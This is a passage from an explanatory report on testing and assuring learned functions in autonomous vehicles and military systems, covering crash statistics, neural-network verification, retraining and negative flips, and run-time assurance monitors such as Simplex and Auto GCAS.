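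Jang also found that the crash narratives, which operators write themselves, can omit police involvement. A language model applied a written version of the reasonable-person standard to the narratives. Among crashes where another field of the report named a police agency, 46% had a narrative that didn't mention the police and were classified by the model as not reportable. IIHS may therefore have missed some crashes. But even if it missed as many as it counted, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate. The human rate is also too low, because people fail to report many crashes that a reasonable person would. CBT News cites an IIHS estimate that half of all property-damage crashes involving human drivers go unreported.

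There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in these areas. But this evidence is an average over many software releases, and a good average can hide a specific fault. The school bus fault of August 2025, for example, did not appear in the crash statistics because Waymo knew of no collisions from it.

### Why military systems rarely have such a record

Ten supply vehicles that each work 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years to accumulate 3 million hours. Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 18 million hours at an average of 15 miles per hour. Few military programmes have fleets as large as Waymo's, and mine-hunting boats and uncrewed aircraft do not accumulate hours through daily commercial passenger service.

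The hours that military systems do accumulate are also less representative of the conditions they will face. Most come from exercises on familiar ranges, whereas the system may have to work in a country where nobody has tested it, against opponents who paint, cover or jam things to deceive it. An army cannot expect a war to resemble past conditions the way a taxi company can expect next month's traffic to resemble last month's. Many military tasks also have no equivalent of police crash records, so testers have no human failure rate to compare with the system's.

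A military programme may be able to accept a higher failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, while protection against faults favours simple designs. An ordinary test programme can show whether a vehicle meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 journeys. But that would be a poor limit for a vehicle that drives among people in a yard every day, because at 50 journeys a day it permits a failure about every three weeks.

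### What a solver can prove about a network

A proof can cover more cases than any test, as the 40-step check of the transition table showed. To prove something about a network, engineers specify a set of possible inputs, called an input region, and a property that the output should have throughout it. A program called a solver then proves that the property holds everywhere in the region, finds a counterexample (an input for which it fails), or runs out of time.

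A network with two intermediate values is enough to show the method. Its input is the distance d to the nearest object in metres, and its output is a braking command in metres per second squared:

output = max(0, 5 − d) − max(0, 3 − d)

The designers want the output to be at least 1 whenever d is between 0 and 3 metres. The solver calculates that the first part lies between 2 and 5 and the second between 0 and 3, so the output must lie between 2 − 3 = −1 and 5 − 0 = 5. This is inconclusive because the calculation ignores that both parts depend on the same d. The solver then cuts the region into four pieces, each 0.75 metres wide. In every piece the same calculation gives an output between 1.25 and 2.75, which proves the property for all the infinitely many distances from 0 to 3 metres. If the designers extend the region to 4.5 metres, the solver returns d = 4.5 as a counterexample, because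 the output there is only 0.5.

Real networks are harder because each max(0, …) can be either zero or positive, so the number of combinations doubles with each one added. The standard historical example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had computed advice for a fine grid of encounters, but the table took up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

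Each network has 300 of these two-way switches, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that avoids examining most of them. It proved, for example, that the networks they tested never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, approaching and within a certain range of distances. It found counterexamples to some other properties.

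Later solvers can handle much larger networks, but often only over much smaller regions of input. In 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such solvers, included an image classifier with about 138 million constants. The solvers had to analyse how it responded to slight changes in the pixels of particular pictures. The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that engineers can prove particular networks robust, but that the methods can have difficulty scaling to large ones.

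### Pixels and people

The same kind of proof is possible for the supply vehicle's camera. In the earlier score based on 10,000 pixels, changing each pixel by up to one grey level can lower the sum by at most 10. If the sum for a picture of a worker is 12, it therefore stays at 2 or above, so the score stays above 0.5 and the vehicle stops. The proof covers 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, far more than anybody could test.

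But all of these pictures look the same to a person. If the worker takes one step to the left, many pixels change by 50 or 100 levels, and the proof no longer applies. The developers could prove the property again for the new picture and for thousands of others, but the proofs would cover only thousands of tiny regions, with unexamined space between them.

Developers want to prove that the network's score exceeds 0.5 for every picture that shows a person within 8 metres. A solver needs a formula over pixel values that defines this set of pictures, and nobody has one. If such a formula existed, the vehicle could use it instead of the network. A proof of robustness also assumes that the label of the original picture is correct. If the network has learned to give a score of 0.4 to a worker with only an elbow visible, the solver may prove that the network still misses this worker when the picture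 changes slightly.

ACAS Xu avoided this difficulty because its inputs are physical quantities. "Straight ahead and approaching" translates directly into ranges of angles and speeds, and the original table provided a reference for the right advice. But the proof assumes that the aircraft's sensors measure those quantities correctly. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the description may not match the world.

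Proof is therefore most useful for learned functions with a few meaningful inputs. If the supply vehicle's path function receives positions and viewing distances as numbers, the developers could use a solver to check whether it ever commands more than 0.5 metres per second in the lane behind the lorries. A counterexample would give them the exact inputs for which it does. For the person detector, they still depend on tests with pictures of people.

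### The Pentagon's rules for operational tests

In the US armed forces, operational testing shows whether a system works in realistic conditions with its intended users. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in effect since 9 December 2024, sets out how to do this for systems with AI. Under the manual, developers fit the model to a training set, tune it with a validation set and check the finished model on a test set that they share with the testers. The testers keep a fourth, independent test set to themselves. This set must share no examples with the other three, must represent real operations, and must contain both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

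Secrecy matters because developers who can see the test results can submit whichever version scored best, even if it did so by chance. Suppose they produce 20 versions of the person detector, and each misses one person in 1,000. On a test set with 3,000 different people, each version has a 5% chance of a perfect result. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 is perfect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developers will probably have a version that passes, even though each version would fail such a test 19 times out of 20.

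The manual also requires testers to evaluate the model inside the complete system, including its effect on the people who use it. They must define what makes a test adequate, for example by measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the operating environment. The techniques the manual lists include combinatorial testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. Simulation may cover rare and dangerous conditions if the programme has verified, validated and accredited the simulator. Once the system is in service, testers must support its monitoring and make it possible to detect changes in incoming data in time.

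These requirements are sensible, and several address the assumptions behind the 3/p bound. But the manual sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum failure rate, so each programme decides how much evidence is enough. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, finds in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each service sets its own thresholds for evidence, including sample sizes and valid statistical methods, and need not accept another service's results.

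The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the supply vehicle's person detector, which learned from labelled pictures, but not the path function, which learned from rewards, or language models that plan a robot's actions. The department has yet to write corresponding rules for the learned functions with the most freedom to decide.

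Courtney still treats the manual as current in April 2026, but describes new pressure on the time available for testing. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War (formerly called the Secretary of Defense) demanded that the department be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Operational testing has a basis in statute, but the board could presumably waive some of the manual's detailed procedures.

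A vehicle running nonstop for 30 days accumulates 720 hours. If it has no failures, testers can claim a failure rate below one in 240 hours. To support a claim of one in a million hours in the same time, they would need more than 4,000 vehicles.

According to Courtney, Congress's defence authorisation act for 2026 requires a team from across the department to be formed by June 2026. The team must develop a common framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. This framework could specify how many failure-free trials a given claim requires, which the manual leaves to each programme.

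## What happens to the safety evidence when the system is retrained or keeps learning?

Test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. The supply vehicle might pass 3,000 staged step-outs, and the next day its developers might add pictures of people in winter coats to the training data, retrain the person detector and install it. Retraining may change every constant in the detector, and nobody would have tested the new version.

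FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US civil aviation regulator published in 2024, distinguishes "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing there. Developers can also retrain a learned function offline and reissue it, which makes three cases. For the supply vehicle, the earlier evidence fares as follows:

| Evidence | Frozen function | Retrained and reissued | Changes itself in operation |
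|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a wrong path | still applies | still applies | still applies |
| Check of the transition table | still applies | still applies | applies if learning cannot alter the table |
| Tests of the motor controller's speed limit | still apply | still apply | apply if learning cannot alter the controller |
| Checks of the training labels | still apply | apply to the old pictures only | do not cover what the vehicle collects itself |
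| Solver proofs about the network | still apply | need a new run | lapse at the next change |
| Staged trials and failure-free journeys | apply while conditions in the yard stay the same | need repeating | lapse at the next change |

The evidence that remains valid after retraining mostly concerns parts outside the network. This is another reason to enforce a requirement such as the speed limit in the motor controller.

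The yard can change after the function is frozen. If the workers get dark uniforms, the old trials no longer represent the people the vehicle meets. The data that the function uses can also change. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide allows a system with learning switched off to keep updating data that it uses together with its decision logic. If the supply vehicle keeps its own map of parked lorries, it will choose different routes as the map changes, although its constants stay the same. The guide's glossary counts changes to a system's "knowledge base" as learning, so it is unclear whether updating the map would qualify. Either way, a cautious programme would test the path function with outdated and wrong maps.

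### How a learning mode works

In a learning mode, a system may change its own decision logic. According to the Department of Defense, any change after validation nullifies that validation, so the system must not act on new logic until someone has validated it. Designers therefore have to keep the new logic separate from the logic in use.

In the supply vehicle, the process could begin with a recorder that saves pictures, person scores and every press of the override button. A training computer uses these records to fit a new set of constants, called the candidate, and stores it where the driving software cannot read it. The developers then run the candidate on their test pictures and in shadow, where it receives the same live pictures as the installed detector but its scores go only to a log. At ten pictures a second, an hour of driving gives 36,000 pictures. If the two detectors disagree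 on one in 1,000, people have to review only 36. Finally, an engineer installs the candidate while the vehicle is parked, checks that the file is identical to the validated one, and keeps the old version in case the new one has to be removed.

Shadow running has two limitations. If both detectors miss a person, they do not disagree, so nobody reviews that picture. And if the candidate is a new path function, the vehicle never drives its paths, so the log does not show what would have happened if it had.

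Under the 2021 guide, operators should be able to switch learning mode off, which works only if the designers have isolated learning from the behaviour that testers have already validated. The Department of Defense also warns that onboard learning uses computing resources the system needs to operate. In the supply vehicle, this could delay path planning by a second, long enough for the vehicle to drive onto a footpath.

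A vehicle that learns from its own journeys can also mislabel its training data. Suppose it labels a picture 0 whenever it drove on and hit nobody. A picture of someone who then jumped out of the way gets the same label as a picture of an empty lane, so every narrow escape trains the detector to ignore people. The FAA likewise expects that learning systems may pick up inaccurate information and become less safe than they were at approval.

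The Department of Defense's guide is not entirely consistent about when learning may take effect. It rules out acting on unvalidated behaviour, but also allows learning mode to be on during a mission if the value of the modified behaviour justifies the risk. These statements are compatible if learning can affect only behaviour that does not matter for safety, which is roughly what one of the guide's design precepts requires. With that restriction, the supply vehicle could learn when to recharge its battery, but not when to stop for a person.

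### Identical machines that learn separately

The Department of Defense notes that if one of a family of identical machines keeps learning after deployment, its behaviour may become unique. Even a very simple learning rule can cause this. Suppose each supply vehicle stops when its person score exceeds a threshold, which it adjusts with experience. The threshold starts at 0.5, rises by 0.01 after every needless stop and falls by 0.05 whenever an operator has to stop the vehicle for a person.

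Two vehicles leave the factory with the same software and follow the same rule for adjusting their thresholds. The first works among crates and makes 20 needless stops, which raises its threshold to 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.70. The second works near the canteen, makes five needless stops and needs the operator to intervene twice, so its threshold is 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.45. Only the second vehicle now stops for a person who scores 0.6. If they exchange workplaces, the first vehicle will operate near the canteen with the threshold it learned among crates.

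Testers also cannot pool results from vehicles that learn separately. If ten vehicles running the same frozen system each complete 300 journeys without a failure, testers can count 3,000 journeys and claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the vehicles have learned separately, they are ten different systems with 300 journeys each. Testers can then claim a failure rate below one in 100 for each vehicle at best, and not even that if it was still changing during the journeys.

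The Department of Defense suggests that programmes consider resynchronising learned behaviour across machines of the same type. The developers of the supply vehicle could pool the recordings from all ten vehicles, train one candidate, validate it once and install it on each of them. The fleet would learn more slowly, but its continuous learning would become ordinary retraining, for which at least some methods exist.

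### A better average can hide new failures

Suppose the developers test the old and retrained detectors on the same 10,000 difficult pictures, each showing a person within 8 metres. The old detector finds 9,500 of these people and the new one finds 9,600, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96%.

| | New detector finds the person | New detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector found the person | 9,300 | 200 |
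| Old detector missed the person | 300 | 200 |

The new detector has corrected 300 errors and introduced 200. The average alone does not show this, because a gain of one percentage point could also come from 100 corrections and no new errors, or from 500 corrections and 400 new errors.

Whether the update makes the yard safer depends on how often each situation occurs there. Suppose that all 300 corrections are among 600 pictures of people in falling snow, and all 200 new errors are among 400 pictures of people crouching. If the vehicle meets a person in falling snow on one journey in 10,000, the old detector missed such a person on one journey in 20,000. If it meets a person crouching on one journey in 1,000, the new detector misses such a person on one journey in 2,000. Misses of these two kinds are ten times as frequent with the new detector, even though it is more accurate.

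Researchers call a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. In the invented test, the negative flip rate is 200 / 9,500, or 2.1%. Some measured rates are higher. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the old models had solved 121 to 296 tasks, depending on the pair of releases, and the new ones failed 17 to 40 of those. Every new model therefore failed at least 17 / 296, or 5.7%, of the tasks its predecessor had solved. On HumanEval, a smaller set of programming tasks, the new models failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 tasks that the old ones had solved, which is at least 10 / 125, or 8%.

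These rates do not apply directly to the vision model in a vehicle. A new release of a language model is a much bigger change than another round of training on extra images, and Sheng and Lu took only one answer from each model. The results do show that negative flips are common in updates that developers released as improvements.

Testers would save a lot of work if they could predict which cases will flip. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old model's. No signal was best for every task and every update, and the old model's low confidence only partly explained the flips. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips are most likely when developers add classes, and that even answers the old model gave with high confidence can flip. If the supply vehicle's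 developers add a class for forklifts, they should therefore retest its detection of people, including the easy cases.

### Limiting new errors and repeated tests

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises methods that cap the negative flip rate or train the new model partly to imitate the old one. Other methods keep the old model and choose between the two models' answers case by case. This choice is easy for the supply vehicle because a needless stop is usually harmless. The vehicle can run both detectors and stop when either finds a person. It then misses only the 200 people whom both detectors miss, compared with 400 for the new detector alone, but it needs more computing power and stops for everything that either detector mistakes for a person.

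Developers still need to test each new version. Under the guide to MIL-STD-882E, they have to repeat all the detector's tests whenever they change it, which discourages frequent updates. They can reduce the work by organising the tests by hazard. A regression set, a collection of cases that every new version has to pass, could contain a group of cases for each unsafe control action from the STPA. Each group would have its own pass mark, which a new version would have to reach whatever its average score. In the example, a group of cases showing crouching people would have stopped the update, because the new detector missed half of them.

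Such a set has to cover the whole vehicle. Testing only the changed part could have missed Waymo's school bus fault, for example. The set also needs new cases, because developers who see the same cases at every release will eventually fit the detector to them.

A buyer and a developer can also agree in advance which changes need only a short test. For the supply vehicle, they might allow new training pictures but not new classes, a different camera or a different threshold. Every version would have to pass the regression set and produce no negative flip when a person is within the stopping distance of 3 metres. Any change beyond these limits would require the full test programme. US law has permitted a similar arrangement for medical devices since the end of 2022. If the Food and Drug Administration approves a manufacturer's plan for future changes, the manufacturer can make those changes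 without a new application.

The limits must apply to behaviour, because a limit on how far the constants may move would be easier to check but would give almost no assurance of safety. The earlier score used 10,000 weights, each +0.001 or −0.001. If training lowers each weight by 0.00001, or 1% of its size, and the average grey level is 100, the sum falls by 10,000 × 0.00001 × 100 = 10. A person score of 0.993 then becomes 0.007.

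In a staged release, the operators install the new version on one vehicle before the others, which protects the fleet against frequent faults but does little about rare ones. The 300 journeys that vehicle completes in six days will very probably reveal a fault that occurs on one journey in 100, but a fault that occurs on one journey in 1,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing.

Monitoring for distribution shift can give a warning before anything has gone wrong. In the earlier example, the vehicle meets people in dark coats, whom its detector sometimes misses, far more often in winter than in summer. At 50 journeys a day, a program that counts dark coats among the people the detector finds will count about one every 20 days in summer and two or three a day in winter. The increase shows up within days, whereas the first miss takes 40 days on average. But this works only if somebody has thought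 of counting dark coats. To find shifts that nobody anticipated, people have to look through a random sample of recent pictures.

### Aviation rules for learning in operation

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for AI that does not keep learning in operation. Every retrained version needs its own safety assurance, and the FAA acknowledges that this limits how often developers can issue one. It wants methods that require effort in proportion to the size of the revision, but its roadmap does not provide them. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a system that learns in operation, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It regards this as a research topic that may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. The FAA is more restrictive than the Department of Defense, whose guide leaves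 room for a programme to accept the risk for a particular mission.

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), named sensitivity to model updates as an assurance challenge in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. It advised the authorities to ask applicants how they detect data drift and declining performance after deployment, but set no standard that the answers must meet. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA has yet to respond to comments on its proposed general standards, which cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A June 2026 concept paper also covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present, but it too is still a proposal.

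### Updating at once or waiting for the tests

Long tests prolong the risk from a known fault if the faulty version stays in service. Suppose a fleet of ten supply vehicles makes 500 journeys a day, and a fault in the detector makes them hit a person on one journey in 20,000. The developers have a correction that needs 30 days of testing. In that time the fleet makes 15,000 journeys and has an average of 0.75 collisions caused by the fault.

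Suppose the operators install the correction untested. It removes the old fault, but with probability q it introduces a new one that causes a collision on one journey in 1,000. If they keep the bad version for all 30 days, they can expect 15 collisions, compared with 0.75 from the old fault, so updating at once is better only if q is below 0.75 / 15, or 5%. If they return to the old version after the first collision, which comes after about two days, they can expect 1.7 collisions from a bad update, the first one plus 0.7 from the old fault over the remaining 28 days. The limit on q then rises to 0.75 / 1.7, or about 44%. Being able to go back quickly can therefore matter more than a moderate improvement in the developers' skill.

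The developers do not know q, and they should not rely on collisions to reveal faults. They usually have a better option, because people can avoid a fault they already know about. Operators can drive the vehicles by remote control where the fault matters, or keep them out of that area until the tests are complete, as Waymo did with flooded roads. Waiting for the tests then leads to late deliveries rather than injuries. The Department of Defense recommends "flexible autonomy", the ability to switch individual autonomous behaviours on and off after deployment without reprogramming, partly so that people can withdraw a behaviour they no longer trust.

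A military unit may not be able to withdraw a system while an update is tested. If an opponent finds a pattern of paint that hides vehicles from a drone's detector, withdrawing the drone gives the opponent what it wanted, and every week of testing prolongs the unit's disadvantage in combat. This is the best argument for fast updates, but it applies only to the functions that the opponent is attacking. It doesn't justify skipping the tests for a supply vehicle in a yard at home, yet the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models is the same in both cases.

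## Can a simpler program keep a learned one within safe limits?

The speed limit in the supply vehicle's motor controller holds however often the developers retrain the path function. But it applies only in the lane behind the lorries, so it does not help when a crate falls off a lorry elsewhere. Run-time assurance extends the same principle to changing situations by having a simpler, verified program check a complex function during operation and override it when a limit is near.

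### The check before each command

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, divide the control software into a primary controller, which pursues the mission, and a separate mechanism, which only enforces safety. The primary controller can be a learned function, a conventional program or a human pilot. In the simplest version, the software repeats four steps many times a second:

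1. The learned function proposes a command, such as a speed or a steering angle.
2. A monitor calculates where the vehicle would be a moment later, and how fast it would be moving, if it carried out the command.
3. The monitor calculates whether a backup controller could still bring the vehicle to safety from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup controller takes over.

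The monitor needs a measurement of the vehicle's current situation and a model of how the vehicle moves, but it doesn't need information about how the learned function produced its command.

### Recoverable states

The state of a moving vehicle includes its position and speed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against collisions, but no driver could prevent the crash. A monitor that checked only whether the vehicle was already breaking a rule would intervene too late.

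The monitor therefore uses the smaller set of recoverable states, from which the backup controller can prevent every later violation. Let C be the set of states that break no safety rule, and let φ(t, x) be the state that the vehicle reaches if it starts in state x and the backup controls it for t seconds. The set of recoverable states is then

R = { x : φ(t, x) is in C for all t ≥ 0 }

If F(x, u) is the state that follows when the vehicle carries out command u in state x, the switching rule is:

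- If F(x, u) is in R, carry out u.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's command.

A vehicle that starts in R and follows this rule never leaves R. When the monitor accepts a command, the next state is in R because the monitor has just checked it. When the monitor rejects a command, the backup moves the vehicle along a path that stays within the safety rules throughout, so the next state is again in R. The same argument applies at every later step, so it covers journeys of any length, as the 40-step check of the transition table does. It would hold even if the learned function produced random numbers.

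The monitor can check the condition "for all t ≥ 0" with a finite calculation, because it only has to follow the backup path until the vehicle reaches a state it can maintain indefinitely. For a ground vehicle, this is usually standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane can circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit.

### A faster supply vehicle

Suppose the owner of the yard buys a faster version of the supply vehicle for a private road between two sites. Its specifications are also invented. It travels at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour) and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. When the monitor decides to stop the vehicle, the motor cuts out at once and the brakes begin to act 0.3 seconds later. A learned function chooses the speed and steering, and the monitor uses a laser scanner to measure the distance d to the nearest object in the lane.

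The vehicle covers 10 × 0.3 = 3 metres before the brakes act and 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres while braking, so it needs 15.5 metres to stop. At any speed v, its state is recoverable if

d ≥ 0.3v + v²/8

The monitor applies this condition to the state that would follow the proposed command. If it checks ten times a second, a vehicle at a constant 10 metres per second moves 1 metre between checks, so the monitor must intervene when d falls below 16.5 metres. Suppose the learned function commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second, the vehicle would be 1.01 metres closer and travelling at 10.2 metres per second, and would need about 16.07 metres to stop. The monitor therefore accepts the command only if d is at least 17.08 metres.

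The monitor now controls whether the vehicle brakes in time, so it needs the analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires at index 1. That analysis is feasible because the monitor's rule is a few lines of arithmetic and one comparison, which reviewers can check against a written requirement.

Designers of more complicated vehicles often can't find a formula for R, so the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this adapts more easily to changes in the surroundings, but that the prediction can become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

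### What a wrong measurement does

The formula guarantees a stop in time only if its numbers are right. Suppose the monitor starts braking at the last moment, when the scanner reads 15.5 metres:

| Difference from the model | True distance when the monitor acts | Distance needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.5 m | 15.5 m | no impact |
| scanner reads 5 m too much | 10.5 m | 15.5 m | 6.3 m/s |
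| wet road halves the braking | 15.5 m | 28 m | 7.1 m/s |
| person walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s | 15.5 m | 19.7 m | 4.5 m/s |

With the range error, the vehicle has 7.5 metres left when the brakes begin to act, and it hits the object at 6.3 metres per second (23 kilometres per hour). The monitor followed its rule correctly in every row. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

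The usual remedy is a conservative margin. If the scanner can be wrong by up to 5 metres in either direction, the monitor can require a reading of at least 20.5 metres, which ensures that the true distance is at least 15.5. The drawback is that the vehicle will sometimes brake for an object 25.5 metres away. It must also slow down at bends if the monitor treats the end of the visible road as an object. When the scanner reads 15.5 metres to that point, only 10.5 remain after the margin, so the vehicle is limited to about 8 metres per second instead of 10.

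A vehicle can also check its model while it drives. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) added an uncertainty monitor to the usual switching rule, so that the backup can also take over after certain physical failures. In the faster supply vehicle, such a monitor could compare the expected and actual deceleration each time the vehicle brakes gently. If the vehicle slows only half as much as expected, the software can assume a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared instead of 4, correcting the error before an emergency.

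### From factory upgrades to an aviation standard

Run-time assurance originated in work on industrial software, not as a remedy for AI. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) set out to let companies change the software of a running factory. They describe a plant whose manager refused to install a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

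The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority's output. This does not protect against a design error, and Ariane 5's backup unit had the same weakness. It also makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the upgrade has no effect because the old program still determines the output. If they upgrade the majority and the new program has a fault, the system fails.

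Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, combines two different programs. A trusted safety unit handles all communication between a new, complex program and the rest of the system, so it can keep the complex program's errors from reaching the machinery. The machinery can be in an operational state, a mishap state or a hazardous state between the two, and safety devices act when it leaves the operational states.

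For a demonstration, Sha and colleagues had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. Members of the audience could rewrite the complex control program while it was running and insert any error they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. This is good evidence that the complex program can be arbitrarily bad without making control worse, but a pendulum has simple, well-known physics, and its controller doesn't have to avoid people.

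The international standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into requirements for unmanned aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM first published the standard, F3269, in 2017 and approved the present edition, F3269-21, on 15 July 2021. ASTM listed that edition as active in March 2026, and GlobalSpec listed it as the most current in June 2026.

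The standard applies to any "complex function", meaning one that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance. It requires four verified components around that function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor decides which function should be in control, a switch carries out that decision, and one or more recovery functions supply safe commands.

ASTM distinguishes the bounds the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For the faster supply vehicle, the bound is contact with an object, and the threshold is the stopping distance plus any margin. Designers have to account for all the time between the sensor's measurement and the end of the recovery. If the scanner takes 0.2 seconds to process a measurement and the designers do not include this in their 0.3-second delay, the vehicle will need 2 metres more to stop than they calculated.

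They must also work out the conditions in which the protection exists, which ASTM calls coverage. If D_M is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor detects trouble and D_R is the set in which at least one recovery function works, the coverage is

D_M ∩ D_R

Suppose the vehicle's scanner works on dry and icy roads but not in fog, and its brakes are adequate on dry roads and in fog but not on ice. The vehicle is then protected only on a dry road in clear air, where both work. The standard requires designers to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage.

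Learned functions need an arrangement like this to control military aircraft. *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), a US Air Force airworthiness advisory, warns that such functions typically do not meet all the verification criteria for safety-critical software. It says programme offices may have to develop specific architectures, but does not prescribe one.

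### Deterministic checkpoints

In August 2021, the Department of Defense introduced the term "deterministic checkpoint" in its guide on unmanned systems. At such a checkpoint, a person or verified software reviews the action the system's software has planned and can stop it. A supervised autonomous system carries out the action unless the reviewer intervenes, while a semi-autonomous one needs the reviewer's approval first. The guide cites the 2017 edition of F3269 as an example of how to build such a checkpoint in software.

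The word "deterministic" is slightly misleading, because a frozen neural network is normally deterministic too. A checkpoint is useful because somebody has specified which actions it must stop and verified that it stops them. A human reviewer therefore provides a different kind of assurance, although the guide uses the same term for both.

Checkpoints in a mission plan may also run much less often than a run-time monitor's checks. If the software checks the vehicle's route only once, before departure, it will miss a lorry that parks across the road five minutes later. The vehicle needs both a checkpoint for the plan and a monitor that keeps checking while the vehicle carries it out. The Department of Defense also suggests that checkpoints should confirm that the autonomous function decides fast enough for its task, and should have alternative actions ready. For example, if the learned function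 stops sending commands, the checkpoint should start the backup instead of waiting for a command to review.

### How much the learned function still matters

For the faster supply vehicle, engineers could claim, for example, that on a dry road in clear air the vehicle will not run into a stationary object that the scanner detects in its lane, if the range error is at most 5 metres and the brakes achieve at least 4 metres per second squared. The claim holds whatever the learned function commands. Hobbs and colleagues therefore argue that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the primary controller. This solves part of the retraining problem, because retraining the function invalidates its existing test results but not this claim.

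A real monitor and backup can fail, however, so the quality of the learned function still matters. Suppose the combination fails on one in 10,000 occasions when the vehicle needs it. If the learned function makes a dangerous proposal on one journey in 100, a dangerous proposal gets through on one journey in a million. If a retrained version makes ten dangerous proposals on every journey, one gets through on about one journey in 1,000, which makes the vehicle a thousand times more dangerous with the same monitor and backup.

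For this reason, ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex function. Developers should record how often the monitor intervenes. If it intervenes more often after an update, they should treat the increase as a fault in the new version, even if the backup has prevented every accident.

Testers can examine the monitor separately by deliberately triggering it, as with the staged step-outs. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 10,000. Testers can multiply this rate by the frequency of dangerous proposals only if the monitor is no more likely to fail in situations that confuse the learned function. This is doubtful if both use the same sensor.

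The backup itself can be partly unverified. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which even a neural network can propose recovery paths. A verified monitor checks each path, and the vehicle keeps the latest one that passed. If the network fails to propose another safe path, the vehicle follows the stored one to its end. Engineers have to trust the monitor and the model it uses, but not the program that proposes the paths.

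### A backup for aircraft that cannot stop

The best-known system of this kind in service monitors human pilots. The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on F-16 fighters in 2014. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take in a fixed recovery manoeuvre, rolling its wings level and then pulling up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

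In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The case shows that a simple backup can succeed when the primary controller has failed completely, although the primary controller here was a person.

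The designers gave priority to doing no harm, then to not interfering with the pilot, and only then to preventing collisions. Avoiding interference also helps prevent collisions, because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and one told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so. To find out how late the system could activate, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the researchers decided that an activation was unwanted if it came more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could recover.

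An unmanned vehicle cannot copy all of these choices. Auto GCAS must not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which is reasonable while a pilot is flying. The faster supply vehicle has no pilot to take over, so it should stop if its scanner fails. Under the Department of Defense's guide, a system should likewise enter a predetermined safe state after a safety-significant failure.

### Too many interventions

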